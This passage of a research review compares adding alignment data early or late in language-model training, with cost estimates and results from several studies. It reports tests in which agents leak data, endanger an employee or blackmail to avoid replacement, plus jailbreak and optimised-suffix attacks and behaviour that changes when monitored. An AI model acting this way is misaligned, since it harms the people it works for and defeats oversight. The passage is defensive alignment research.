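Post-training changed the order. The model with documents throughout had the lowest rate, at 13.2%, followed by the continuation model at 15.2%. The midtraining-only model did much worse than both, though as a base model it had looked better than the one with documents throughout. Tice and colleagues used different prompts for base and post-trained models, so the exact size of each change is uncertain. But a developer who chose the entry point by testing base models would have ranked the options wrongly.

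Tice and colleagues also trained models on documents about AIs that misbehave. When these documents appeared throughout training, the post-trained model had a misalignment rate of 26.9%, compared with 34.9% for a model with no added documents. When they appeared only in midtraining or in the continuation, the rate rose to about 45%. The documents therefore seem to have helped only when they were included from the start. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. However, they have no clear explanation for why the misalignment rate of the model trained on these documents throughout had already begun to fall during midtraining.

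Adding the documents late led to a slightly lower alignment tax, 2 percentage points with either late option compared with 4 with documents throughout. The model trained with documents throughout lost 11 points on an easy science test, where the late models lost 2, but the late models lost more on a broad test of factual knowledge. Adding documents throughout also changed the order of the rest of the training data, which can change scores by itself.

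### Separating timing from amount

The model with alignment documents throughout its training run saw 11 times as many tokens of them as either late model. Its small lead over the continuation model could therefore come from the early start, the additional documents, or chance.

The cleanest comparison is between the throughout model and the midtraining-only model. Both had the same documents in midtraining, but the throughout model had another 5 billion tokens of them in pretraining. After post-training, the misalignment rate was 13.2% for the throughout model and 24.2% for the midtraining-only model. The early documents appear to have helped, but nobody tested whether adding those 5 billion tokens to midtraining instead would have helped as much.

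The gap between 13.2% and 15.2% is too small to show which approach is better. The standard errors are 1.5 and 0.7 points, and they reflect only changes in the wording and order of the questions. If the errors are independent, the 2-point gap is about 1.2 times its standard error. The gap nearly disappears (9.3% against 9.4%) when the prompt tells the model that it is helpful, honest and harmless. Tice and colleagues repeated the comparison on models whose earlier training text had almost no discussion of AI. The continuation did better without a system prompt (11.9% against 15.6%) but worse with the helpful, honest and harmless prompt (12.4% against 7.3%).

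Late entry also covers more than one option. The midtraining-only and continuation models used the same 500 million tokens of alignment documents, but their rates after post-training differed by 9 points. The documents made up 1% of the text in midtraining and half of it in the continuation. The continuation model's better result could be due to the later position, the higher concentration or variation between runs.

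*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* controls for the amount of alignment data by giving the same data to models that receive it early in training and models that receive it late. The researchers wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, autonomy and the use of power. A language model then added a first-person reflection to about 10% of the pretraining documents, commenting on each document in light of those articles. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training text. The same special marker preceded each reflection and opened the assistant's answers in post-training, to connect the voice of the reflections with the assistant.

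One model trained on reflections from the first token of pretraining, and another only in midtraining, which in this study means the final stretch of pretraining, when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) falls to zero. That stretch repeated the annotated documents, but the midtraining model was trained only to predict the reflections. Both models therefore learned from the same set of reflections. Both had 3 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens and went through the same supervised fine-tuning.

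With the amount of alignment data fixed, adding it early gave better results on tests of values. In one test, models chose between two options in a dilemma, at least one of which involved behaviour such as deception or power-seeking. The early model chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the midtraining model, which did no better than a model trained without reflections. In another test, models had to pick which of four actions followed the constitution, without being shown the constitution. The early model answered 66.7% correctly, compared with 55.2% for the model without reflections. On the hardest third of these questions, the early model scored 14 points higher than the midtraining model.

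The improvement did not extend to corrigibility failures, in which an AI actively resists human attempts to modify its behaviour or objectives. The model without reflections chose the risky option least often in these cases. Corrigibility matters a great deal for alignment, so a better average on the dilemmas does not establish that early reflections make a model safer.

As in the experiment by Tice and colleagues, tests of the base models were a poor guide to the effect of an early start, which became clear only after post-training. Before post-training, the early model scored 52.1% on the constitution questions and the model without reflections scored 49.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. On the dilemmas, the gap between the same two models grew from 2.8 points before post-training to 18.2 afterwards. Tice and colleagues, by contrast, found large differences between base models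 that shrank or reversed after post-training.

The gain on the dilemmas also depended on the fine-tuning answers. It appeared when they came from the same generator, following the same constitution, as the reflections, but mostly disappeared with the original answers to the same prompts. To check that the early data contributed something of its own, the researchers removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The early model still cited the missing articles at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the model without reflections never cited them.

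This may help explain why adding alignment data early had such a small advantage in the study by Tice and colleagues. Their post-training safety data dealt mostly with misuse and had little in common with their documents on deception and power-seeking. Better-matched post-training might have increased the benefit of the early documents, though it might have helped models that received the documents late just as much.

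Research on other kinds of data also somewhat supports starting early. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* cites *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (Baek and colleagues, 2026) and Feng and colleagues (2026) as evidence that early exposure makes models better at adapting to specialised subjects and more resistant to later fine-tuning.

### Refusals, decoding methods and later fine-tuning

The case for adding alignment data early is weaker when the aim is to make the model refuse harmful requests. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the model given this data in midtraining resisted jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training) as well as the model given it early, or slightly better. The researchers suspect that recent exposure to reflections strengthens the refusals learned in post-training.

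Sam and colleagues studied refusals in more detail. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, starting with only safe text and adding the safety interventions of Maini and colleagues after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. These interventions were the rewritten pages, the refusal dialogues and, in one set of runs, harmful pages with a warning marker inserted at random points. They also trained one model on safe text throughout.

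The best time to introduce alignment data depended on the decoding method, the procedure that turns the model's predictions into an answer. Standard decoding draws each token at random from the model's ten most probable choices. With this method, the safest models were those whose alignment data started 20% or 60% of the way through the training run, both before and after instruction tuning. The least safe base model was the one trained only on safe text, which included no harmful material in a context that explained what was wrong with it.

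The other method, SafeBeam, develops ten partial answers at once and discards the half in which the model assigns the warning marker the highest probability of coming next. This worked best when the interventions started at 0%. The method depends on the model recognising harmful text well enough to predict the marker, and an early start gives it more training at this. Sam and colleagues found some support for this explanation. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activations separated safe from harmful text most accurately when the marker had been in the data from the beginning.

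Standard decoding does not use the marker, so it gains less from that practice. Sam and colleagues suggest, without having tested it directly, that a model may benefit from learning general language and facts before training on safety data, because very early safety training could lead to shallow rules. Their results differed for suffixes that a program had optimised to make the model comply. Against these, SafeBeam worked better with a start at 20% or 60%, and timing made no noticeable difference under standard decoding.

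The best start was earlier after the models were fine-tuned further. Sam and colleagues trained them for one pass over a set of school mathematics problems, which contained nothing harmful but could still weaken the models' refusals. Under standard decoding, the models that had started at 20% were then the safest, followed by those that had started at 0%. Under SafeBeam, a 0% start was still the safest. A start at 60% can therefore look good when the developer tests the model but turn out worse after a customer fine-tunes it. Developers that let customers fine-tune their models have more reason to start early.

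Timing and amount are mixed together here as well. The interventions were present for 600 billion tokens of training in the model that started at 0%, 480 billion in the one that started at 20% and 240 billion in the one that started at 60%. Sam and colleagues argue that quantity alone cannot explain the results, because more intervention data did not consistently make models safer. This shows that more is not always better, but a best amount somewhere in the middle would produce the same pattern even if timing had no effect. Separating the two effects would require giving each model the same number of intervention tokens.

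Li and colleagues asked whether alignment data in pretraining adds anything to similar data in post-training. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and inserted a short "safe" or "unsafe" label after every passage of up to 100 words. They ended the text after an unsafe label so that the model would learn to stop. They did the same with the answers in the fine-tuning data. The table shows the share of harmful requests with which the models complied under two attacks.

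| Where the safety labels appeared | Attacker writes the start of the answer | Attacker adds an optimised suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| Both stages | 7.5% | 1.6% |

Labelling only in pretraining did not help or did harm, apparently because fine-tuning on unlabelled answers taught the model to leave the labels out. Labelling only in post-training achieved most of the improvement, and labelling in both stages cut the remaining compliance by more than half. When the attackers could fine-tune the model on harmful examples, the labelling faded quickly if the model had learned it only in post-training, and lasted longer if it had also learned it in pretraining.

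This is good evidence for preparing a model before post-training, but it does not show when to start. The model with labels in both stages was trained with them throughout all 100 billion pretraining tokens, so it had far more exposure to them than the model with labels only in fine-tuning. Li and colleagues suggest that labelling only a later part of pretraining might keep much of the benefit, particularly in larger models, but they did not test this.

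### High concentrations late in training

A developer that decides late to add alignment data might try to compensate by using more of it. Liu and colleagues tested this strategy with computer code. They trained very small models, with 70 million and 160 million parameters, on 128 billion tokens of mostly general web text. They introduced code at points between 12 billion and 105 billion tokens and varied its share of the training text, called its mixture weight, from 10% to 80%. They then fine-tuned the models on Python code and measured how well the models predicted held-out examples.

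An 80% weight on code gave the best result when it started early, but did much worse than a 10% weight when it started at 105 billion tokens. Raising the weight also did not make up for a later start. Results got worse from a 10% weight starting at 42 billion tokens to 20% at 63 billion and 30% at 84 billion. If code stayed in the mixture until the end, those models trained on about 8.6, 13.0 and 13.2 billion tokens of it, so a lack of code cannot explain the later models' worse results. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model becomes less able to adapt to a large change in its data as training goes on.

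A comparison with a complete switch to code supports the same conclusion. A 160-million-parameter model trained on 20% code from 12.6 billion tokens onwards had a prediction error of 2.13 after fine-tuning. A model switched entirely to code at 83 billion tokens had an error of 2.22, even though it was trained on roughly twice as much code. Its error on general web text was also higher. The two runs differed in both the timing and the concentration of code, so the comparison does not show which was responsible.

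The specific weights probably do not transfer to alignment. Liu and colleagues measured how well a model predicts code, which is only loosely comparable to whether it chooses an aligned action. They also found that midtraining helped most when the new data, like code, used words and symbols that were rare in the web text but common in the fine-tuning data. Alignment documents are mostly ordinary prose, so they probably work for a different reason.

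The continuation by Tice and colleagues is a partial counterexample. After 550 billion tokens of other training, the model trained on text that was half alignment documents, and it had the lowest misalignment rate of any base model in the main comparison. Its average capability score was the same as that of the midtraining-only model. But the continuation contained only 500 million tokens of alignment documents, while a late start at 80% in the code experiment meant about 18 billion tokens of code. Adding concentrated data late may therefore be safe in small amounts but not in large ones.

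The need to vary the starting point and the concentration together does transfer. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the midtraining model trained only on reflections during its reflection stage, while the early model trained on reflections mixed into ordinary text. The midtraining model's reflection stage replaced the normal end of pretraining and ran for about 73,000 steps instead of 25,000, mainly because each sequence held only one document and a lot of padding. If high concentrations work badly late in training, the midtraining model may have done poorly on values because of how the researchers added the reflections, and a less concentrated late mixture might have closed some of the gap.

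### Whether late entry is enough

Tice and colleagues conclude that alignment documents still work when added late and may not be needed from the start. Their results support the first claim well. After post-training, the continuation model's misalignment rate was less than half that of the model without alignment documents. Adding the documents late also lets a developer revise them without repeating pretraining, so mistakes take much less compute to fix.

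The evidence for the second part is weaker because it compares different amounts of data. In the experiment that held the amount fixed, adding the data early gave a clear advantage on values. However, that experiment has a weakness in how it handled midtraining, and it used first-person reflections, which may work differently from documents about AI.

The best time to introduce alignment data could depend on scale. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the early model beat the midtraining model on the dilemmas by about 4 points at 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and by 19 points at 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. If the gap kept growing with scale, small experiments would understate the value of starting early. But the paper compares only two scales, and both parameters and tokens changed between them. Tice and colleagues' models were more than twice as large and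 showed no comparable advantage over the continuation. All of these models are far smaller than frontier models.

The published error bars leave out variation between training runs, which is the most important source of chance. In the study by Tice and colleagues they reflect the wording of the questions, and in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* they reflect the choice of test items. Neither group repeated its pretraining runs with different random seeds, so nobody knows how much the rates would change if they trained the same model again. A 19-point difference is less likely to be due to chance than a 2-point one, but variation between runs could be large enough to matter for either.

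The tests are also limited. Both studies measured values with multiple-choice questions. The models in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* picked whichever letter came first about 95% of the time, so the researchers presented each constitution question in four orders and combined the results. This measures which option a model assigns a higher probability, and timing could matter more or less for the behaviour of an agent with access to email or code. Neither main comparison included reinforcement learning. OpenAI has since run its own test using the data from Tice and colleagues.

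A better experiment would vary timing and amount separately. With the sizes from Tice and colleagues, one model would get 500 million tokens of alignment documents spread over the whole run, at about 0.1% of the text, and another would get the same documents in midtraining, at 1%. A second pair would get 5.5 billion tokens, at 1% throughout or 11% in midtraining. If the model that got the documents throughout the run did better in both pairs, timing would be the likely cause. If the models with more documents did better regardless of timing, the developer could wait until midtraining and use more. Each version would need several seeds and the same post-training, which should include some data that matches the alignment documents.

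Until someone runs that experiment, the choice depends on the developer's position. A developer that already has a base model can add alignment documents late and expect a real improvement. A developer that hasn't started pretraining has a reason to include some from the start, especially if it cares about the model's values in unfamiliar situations or expects customers to fine-tune the model. It can also add them at both stages. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, a model that read the reflections throughout pretraining and again in midtraining combined the early model's strength on values with the midtraining model's resistance to jailbreaks. It saw every reflection twice, though, so the result doesn't show whether splitting a fixed amount of data between the two stages would work as well.

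## Pricing early and late additions of data

Adding alignment data for the first time takes little compute at any stage. Tice and colleagues spread 5.5 billion tokens of documents through a whole training run, and this took about 200 of the run's 20,000 H100-hours. Changing data that was added early takes much more compute, because the developer has to repeat all the training that followed.

### The cost of several versions

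Suppose a developer tries n versions of its alignment data, counting the first. Compared with training the same model without that data, the additional cost is roughly

C(n) = n(G + T + R) + (n − 1)L + K

where

- G is the cost of generating and filtering the documents for one version;
- T is the cost of training on them;
- R is the cost of training on replay data added to limit forgetting;
- L is the cost of all the other training from the entry point to the end of the run, including post-training;
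- K is the capability that the released version loses, priced as the compute needed to win it back.

L counts only n − 1 times because the developer would have done that training once anyway. Each revision therefore adds G + T + R + L to the total, and G is smaller if only some of the documents change.

For a short continuation after midtraining, R is usually as large as T. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes mixing alignment documents and replay data in equal amounts as standard practice. When documents enter during ordinary midtraining, the rest of the mixture already serves as replay, so R is zero and L covers that text.

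K is the hardest term to estimate because nobody has measured how much more training would restore the few points that Tice and colleagues' models lost on capability benchmarks. If it took 5% more pretraining, K would be about 900 H100-hours, more than four times the compute used to train on the documents. A developer could also keep the total number of tokens fixed by replacing some ordinary text with the documents. T would then add no compute, but K would probably be larger.

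### One revision at three entry points

The run by Tice and colleagues covered 550 billion tokens in about 20,000 H100-hours, or roughly 36 H100-hours per billion tokens. The table uses that rate and leaves out document generation and post-training for now. The dollar figures assume $2.74 per H100-hour, the price of completed rentals in mid-October 2026 according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53.

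| Where the data enters | Tokens to repeat | One revision (H100-hours) | Ten revisions (H100-hours) | Ten revisions (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation after midtraining | 1 billion | 36 | 360 | $1,000 |
| Start of midtraining | 50 billion | 1,800 | 18,000 | $50,000 |
| Start of pretraining | 550 billion | 20,000 | 200,000 | $550,000 |

The differences in time are just as large. On 256 processors, a continuation would take less than ten minutes, a repeated midtraining about seven hours, and a full rerun more than three days. Ten full reruns in a row would take a month.

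A flat rate per token slightly understates the compute needed for late training. Tice and colleagues raised the context from 2,048 tokens in pretraining to 16,384 in midtraining, and relating each token to a longer context takes more compute. This extra compute, as a share of the rest, is about the context length divided by 12 times the model's internal width. With a width of 4,096, typical for a model of this size, the share grows from 4% to 33%. Repeating midtraining would then take closer to 2,300 H100-hours than 1,800. Padding can further raise the compute per useful token, as it did in the last stage of *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*.

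These models are also small. Repeating the 1.9-trillion-token midtraining of the largest K2-Horizon model once would take about 236,000 H100-hours at the same hardware efficiency and cost roughly $650,000.

### How post-training changes the comparison

The figures so far assume that the developer can judge a revision by testing the base model. That is risky, because base-model results put the entry points in the wrong order in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, point out that a developer has to repeat all of post-training after each change to the pretraining text before it can measure the effect. Repeating post-training adds the same amount of compute to each revision, regardless of the stage at which the data was added.

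In the example run, pretraining on 500 billion tokens took about 18,200 H100-hours. The next table adds post-training at 1%, 10% and 100% of that figure.

| Where the data enters | One revision, no post-training | Post-training at 1% | Post-training at 10% | Post-training at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation after midtraining | 36 | 220 | 1,850 | 18,200 |
| Start of midtraining | 1,800 | 2,000 | 3,600 | 20,000 |
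| Start of pretraining | 20,000 | 20,200 | 21,800 | 38,200 |

The 1% column is close to what Tice and colleagues did. They ran supervised fine-tuning on about 4 billion tokens, 0.8% as many as in pretraining, and then a short round of preference training. At that size, repeating midtraining takes nine times as much compute as a continuation. At 10%, it takes twice as much, and at 100%, only a tenth more. Ten revisions in midtraining at 100% would take 200,000 H100-hours, the same as ten full reruns without post-training. Iterating in midtraining therefore takes little compute only while post-training is small, and disclosed post-training has grown from a fraction of a percent of pretraining to more than 10% in DeepSeek's models.

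Reinforcement learning is likely to keep this stage large. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares how much information each kind of training provides. In next-token prediction, each token provides at most about 16 bits early on and perhaps 3 bits later. A reinforcement learning task scored as a pass or a fail provides at most one bit per attempt, and an attempt may run to 10,000 tokens, or to more than a million for long agent tasks. These are upper limits, and partial credit would raise the one for reinforcement learning. But a developer that wants its model to do longer tasks will probably need much more compute to train it, and a change made before this stage means spending that compute again.

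One way to save compute is to screen versions with a shortened post-training. Baines and colleagues used 10% of the tokens in the full Olmo 3 pipeline and left out its reasoning training and reinforcement learning, which they said was to avoid the cost. In the 100% column, a developer could try ten midtraining revisions with a tenth of the usual post-training, then put the best one through the full version, using about 55,000 H100-hours instead of 200,000. This only helps if the revision chosen would also do best after full post-training, and Baines and colleagues found that replacing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning greatly weakened the effect of their midtraining. Another way is to train the change into the base model and add the resulting weight difference to the finished model, which Nutter and colleagues call grafting.

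### The cost of generating documents

Generating data takes more FLOP than training on it only if the generator is over three times as large as the model being trained, because training takes three times as many operations per parameter. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the two would take equal compute if the generator had about 21 billion parameters.

Measured in GPU-hours, the break-even generator size is far smaller, because text generation uses processors inefficiently. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) generated about 33 million tokens per H100-hour with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The run by Tice and colleagues trained on about 27.5 million tokens per H100-hour. If generation speed falls in proportion to model size, generating a token takes as much GPU time as training on it when the generator has only about 2 billion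 parameters. An earlier project in Niklaus and colleagues' comparison generated about 1.1 million tokens per H100-hour with a 70-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a billion tokens take about 900 H100-hours to generate and 36 to train on.

Niklaus and colleagues found that generators above 1 billion parameters brought little or no benefit, although a more complicated rewriting prompt worked better with 4 billion parameters than with 1 billion. Their generators mostly rewrote existing web pages as tables, tutorials or mathematics problems. A generator of alignment documents has to invent a plausible dilemma and give good reasons for the AI's choice, so it may need to be more capable. Tice and colleagues generated about 11 billion tokens, half of them about misbehaving AIs, with open models of 12 to 32 billion parameters and two inexpensive commercial ones.

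A developer can also use an expensive model for only a small part of the work. For *It's All Training* (2026), a frontier model wrote examples to fine-tune two smaller models, which generated most of a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens. Niklaus and colleagues put the compute for generation at about 4,000 H100-hours, or 50 per billion tokens.

Commercial prices vary far more than these figures. The output prices in the table come from OpenAI, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* and, for Claude, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026). Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens costs about $100 at the October rental price. The last column scales that up to give the model size at which one training pass over the documents costs as much as writing them.

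| Generator | Price per million output tokens | Writing 1 billion tokens | Active parameters at which training costs the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | $500 | 35 billion |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, off-peak | $0.66 | $660 | 46 billion |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, off-peak | $1.98 | $1,980 | 140 billion |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $10 | $10,000 | 690 billion |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | $20,000 | 1.4 trillion |
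| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | $50,000 | 3.5 trillion |

For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, writing the documents costs more than training on them with any of these generators. Writing 5.5 billion tokens with GPT-6.1 Sol would cost $55,000, as much as the whole training run. For a model the size of the largest K2-Horizon, training on a billion tokens costs about $340, which is still less than the cost of writing them with GPT-6 Luna. Adding an equal amount of replay data doubles the training cost, which halves every figure in the last column. Discarding half of the generated documents doubles every figure.

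The break-even points also change quickly as prices fall. OpenAI's small model cost $6 per million output tokens in June 2026 and $1.20 after a cut in July, and its successor cost $0.50 in September, according to Woolf. OpenAI charges half price for batch jobs that can wait, which lowers the price of GPT-6 Astra to $25. A laboratory that generates documents with its own model pays only the cost of running it, which outsiders do not know.

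If the generator stays fixed, it takes a smaller share of the total compute as the trained model grows. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), training and running the generator took 26.7% of all H100-hours for a model with 400 million parameters and 19.2% for one with 1.1 billion.

For small models, adding data late has less of a cost advantage when the documents are expensive to produce. Rewriting all 500 million tokens of a late version with GPT-6.1 Sol would cost $5,000. That would raise the cost of a continuation from $100 to $5,100 and the cost of a repeated midtraining from $5,000 to $10,000, so repeating midtraining would cost about twice as much as a continuation instead of fifty times as much. Most revisions should change far less of the data.

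Paying for more documents may not help much either. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compared human-written and synthetic data in post-training at matched budgets. With synthetic data, models made most of their gains within the first few hundred dollars, then levelled off or, in one case, got worse, apparently because data quality limited them. Human-written data became competitive only at more than ten times the largest synthetic budget. The tests covered helpfulness and summarisation, not alignment documents. If alignment data behaves the same way, money would do more good spent on a second version than on a longer first one.

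### What the ability to revise is worth

A first version is often wrong in ways that only testing reveals, as Anthropic's researchers found with their chat-like reinforcement learning environments. Suppose each revision independently has a one-in-five chance of fixing such a problem, and the developer has 20,000 H100-hours for revisions. That is enough for either one full rerun, with a 20% chance of success, or eleven repeats of midtraining, with a 91% chance (1 − 0.8^11) that at least one works.

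Post-training reduces this advantage. If it takes 10% as much compute as pretraining, the budget covers five midtraining revisions, and the chance of success drops to 67%. If it takes as much compute as pretraining, the budget covers only one revision, with the same 20% chance of success as before. Real attempts are not independent. Developers learn from failures, which improves the odds, but every version may share a flaw that nobody has noticed.

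Early data that already works adds little compute if a developer is about to start a pretraining run anyway, because n is 1 and L drops out of the formula. Including 5.5 billion tokens of existing documents in the example run would add about 200 H100-hours, or 1%, though it might also reduce capability. A developer could therefore refine its data through late additions, then include the final version in its next pretraining run. With ten revisions as continuations, each followed by post-training at 1% of pretraining compute, this would take about 2,400 H100-hours, compared with more than 200,000 for making the same revisions from the start of pretraining.

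The plan assumes that documents that work late in training will also work early. Tice and colleagues' aligned documents worked at both stages, but their documents about misbehaving AIs had opposite effects early and late. The next pretraining run may also be many months away, and by then the developer may have changed the rules that the documents explain.

Early data has another advantage if one base model serves many products. Denain and Wu think companies may build some of their unreleased commercial models by training the base of a public model a little further. In the example, adding documents in pretraining takes 200 H100-hours once, while a separate continuation takes 36 for each product, so pretraining takes less compute from the sixth product onward. This matters only if the products diverge before the continuation. If they all start from the same midtrained model, a single continuation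 serves all of them too.

### Whether small runs can replace large ones

Revising data added early in training would take much less compute if developers could test the revisions on small models. A model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on a tenth of the tokens, takes 1% of the compute. Ten complete reruns would then take 2,000 H100-hours instead of 200,000, and adding data late would lose most of its compute advantage.

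There is some evidence that this works for general capabilities. Niklaus and colleagues compared generators of five sizes by training models of 500 million to 6.2 billion parameters on their output. The smallest generator, with 270 million parameters, was the worst for every size of trained model. But the best generator had 1 billion parameters for the two smaller models and 12 billion for the two larger ones. The margins were mostly within the variation between random seeds, so small runs could rule out a bad choice but not pick the best of several good ones.

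Alignment may be harder to predict from small experiments. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, early data had a much smaller advantage in the small experiment than in the large one. Small models also cannot carry out the long agent tasks where misaligned behaviour matters most.

For the same documents and post-training, restarting from a later point always repeats less training, so the order of the three entry points does not depend on such predictions. How much less depends on the relative sizes of the stages. The fifty-fold gap between midtraining and a continuation comes from one run with 50 billion tokens of midtraining. A developer could narrow the gap by adding the documents only in the last few billion tokens of midtraining and saving a checkpoint just before them.

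## How much alignment data to add in midtraining

A developer that adds alignment documents in midtraining can revise them without repeating pretraining, but it has to decide how many to add. Published experiments have used from 1 million to 1.8 billion tokens, and several tried only one amount.

### How alignment midtraining works

The developer writes a specification of the behaviour it wants, which can be a handful of rules or a long document like Claude's constitution. A language model then writes thousands of documents that discuss the specification. The developer mixes these with replay data and trains the base model on the mixture. After that, the developer teaches the model to follow instructions and trains it on demonstrations of the specified behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues used a version of this procedure for Claude.

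A model that receives the same request thousands of times tends to repeat itself, so Baines and colleagues varied the requests. They combined 36 subject areas with 68 document types, such as incident reports, policy memos and oral histories, which gave 2,448 combinations, and assigned each document one part of the rules to cover. One of four models drafted, criticised and rewrote each document. Another model rejected documents that misstated the rules, reasoned incorrectly or added criteria that weren't in the rules, and automatic checks removed near-duplicates and text copied from the specification. About 81% of the documents passed.

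### Model Spec Midtraining

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) argues that demonstrations alone are not enough, because a model can learn many different lessons from the same examples, and some lead to bad behaviour in new situations. Documents that explain why the examples are right could determine which lesson it learns.

To illustrate this, they used two specifications that both called for preferring cream cheese to Brie, one because it is more affordable and the other because of a liking for American culture. They midtrained two copies of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about a different specification, then fine-tuned both on the same chat transcripts about cheese. The model midtrained on the affordability specification then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural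 questions.

When Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models, the effect was smaller and less consistent. They calculated

T(documents and transcripts) − T(transcripts only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

where T is the strength of the value in the finished model. A positive result means that the documents changed what the model learned from the cheese transcripts, beyond the effect that each had separately. With six models and two values there were twelve results. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama scored +0.16 for pro-American values but −0.04 for affordability. In three of the models, the documents about America had a stronger effect without the cheese transcripts than with them. The reproduction was approximate, since some of the original data and scoring code was not public, and it used one training seed per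 model. It suggests that documents can shift a model's values directly but do not reliably steer what it learns later.

The main experiment tested safety with a company email test like that of Kutasov and colleagues, in which the agent can leak data or endanger an employee to avoid being replaced. Li and colleagues wrote a specification about self-preservation, which explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two of Alibaba's open models on 41 million tokens of documents about the specification, then on demonstrations. The demonstrations were single chat exchanges without tools or long context, so the email test was very different from anything in them.

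| Training | Misalignment rate, Qwen2.5-32B | Misalignment rate, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| General instruction tuning only | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations with written reasoning | 5% | 7% |

On Qwen2.5-32B, combining documents and demonstrations worked much better than using either alone. On Qwen3-32B, demonstrations alone removed most of the misalignment, so adding documents could reduce it less. On both models, training on documents and then on demonstrations without reasoning worked better than training only on demonstrations with reasoning. This could help developers who prefer not to train directly on a model's reasoning because they want to monitor it.

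These results have held up better than the cheese experiment. Baines and colleagues tested the released models trained with the full procedure and measured 3% for Qwen2.5-32B and 11% for Qwen3-32B. Their own training runs gave 6% and 11%. On Qwen3-32B, though, they measured 14% for demonstrations alone, so adding the documents lowered the rate by about 3 points, compared with more than 40 on Qwen2.5-32B.

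The content of the documents mattered even when the number of tokens was the same. Li and colleagues compared a specification of five bare rules with two longer versions, one that explained the rules and one that added more detailed subrules. Both longer versions reduced misalignment. The rate at which Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its safety policies to justify a harmful action was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

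### The saving in demonstration data

Li and colleagues also kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. Adding the documents lowered the misalignment rate at every number they tried. It also let the models reach a similar rate with far fewer demonstrations:

| Model | Demonstrations | Approximate reduction in demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|
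| Qwen2.5-32B | Not broken down by type | 40 times |
| Qwen3-32B | Without reasoning | 60 times |
| Qwen3-32B | With reasoning | 10 times |

The 60-fold figure compares the two ends of the range, because the largest number of demonstrations was only 64 times the smallest. In effect, about 1,300 demonstrations with the documents did as well as about 80,000 without them. Each point on these curves comes from a single training seed.

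Needing fewer demonstrations does not always save compute, because training on the documents takes compute too. Suppose adding 41 million tokens of documents lets a developer use 2,000 demonstrations instead of 80,000. With one pass over the data, the two options take equal compute if the 78,000 demonstrations avoided average about 530 tokens each. If the developer also adds 41 million tokens of replay data, that average rises to about 1,050. The documents therefore probably save compute when demonstrations are long and contain reasoning, and probably increase it when they are short.

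Either way, the cost is small. At the October rental price, training a 32-billion-parameter model on 41 million tokens would cost about $20. Writing the documents with GPT-6.1 Sol would cost about $410, plus the cost of any documents the developer discards. The saving matters most when good demonstrations are scarce, for instance because experts have to write or check them.

The documents helped less when there were many demonstrations with reasoning. On Qwen3-32B, demonstrations alone eventually did as well as documents and demonstrations together, with misalignment close to zero in both cases. Li and colleagues note that midtraining may therefore add little when post-training includes a lot of reasoning data. The test cannot settle this, because two models that almost never misbehave on it could still differ on a harder one.

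### Whether the same content would work in fine-tuning

Cho, Tice and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Midtraining*, used a much larger base model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token. They extracted 40 values from Claude's constitution and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write 394 million tokens of documents about them.

The experiment compared a control model trained only on replay data with four models trained on the constitutional documents. These four differed in whether the documents were ordered from the most central values to the most peripheral or in a uniform order, and in whether each document included a block of explicit reasoning. The 394 million tokens include both versions of the documents, about 258 million with the reasoning blocks and 137 million without them, so each of these four models appears to have trained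 on only one of these amounts.

The researchers tested the models after midtraining, after supervised fine-tuning, and after further fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. On average, the models trained on the documents blackmailed less often than the control at each stage, by 18.5, 18.7 and 17.5 percentage points, although fine-tuning made every model more likely to blackmail. The models trained on the documents also gave more aligned answers to safety questions unlike those in their training, and their scores on four capability benchmarks were not measurably lower.

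Other gains disappeared after fine-tuning. Straight after midtraining, the models were better than the control at resisting a user who pushed back over two turns, behaving the same way whether or not they were monitored, and resolving conflicts between values. The researchers suggest that the models mainly learned default behaviour from the documents, which may not be enough when something in the conversation pushes them to act differently.

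Neither the order of the documents nor the reasoning blocks made much lasting difference. The reasoning blocks nearly doubled the number of tokens, so this result is weak evidence that 137 million tokens were already enough. But the extra tokens were a different kind of text, so this doesn't properly test the effect of the amount of data.

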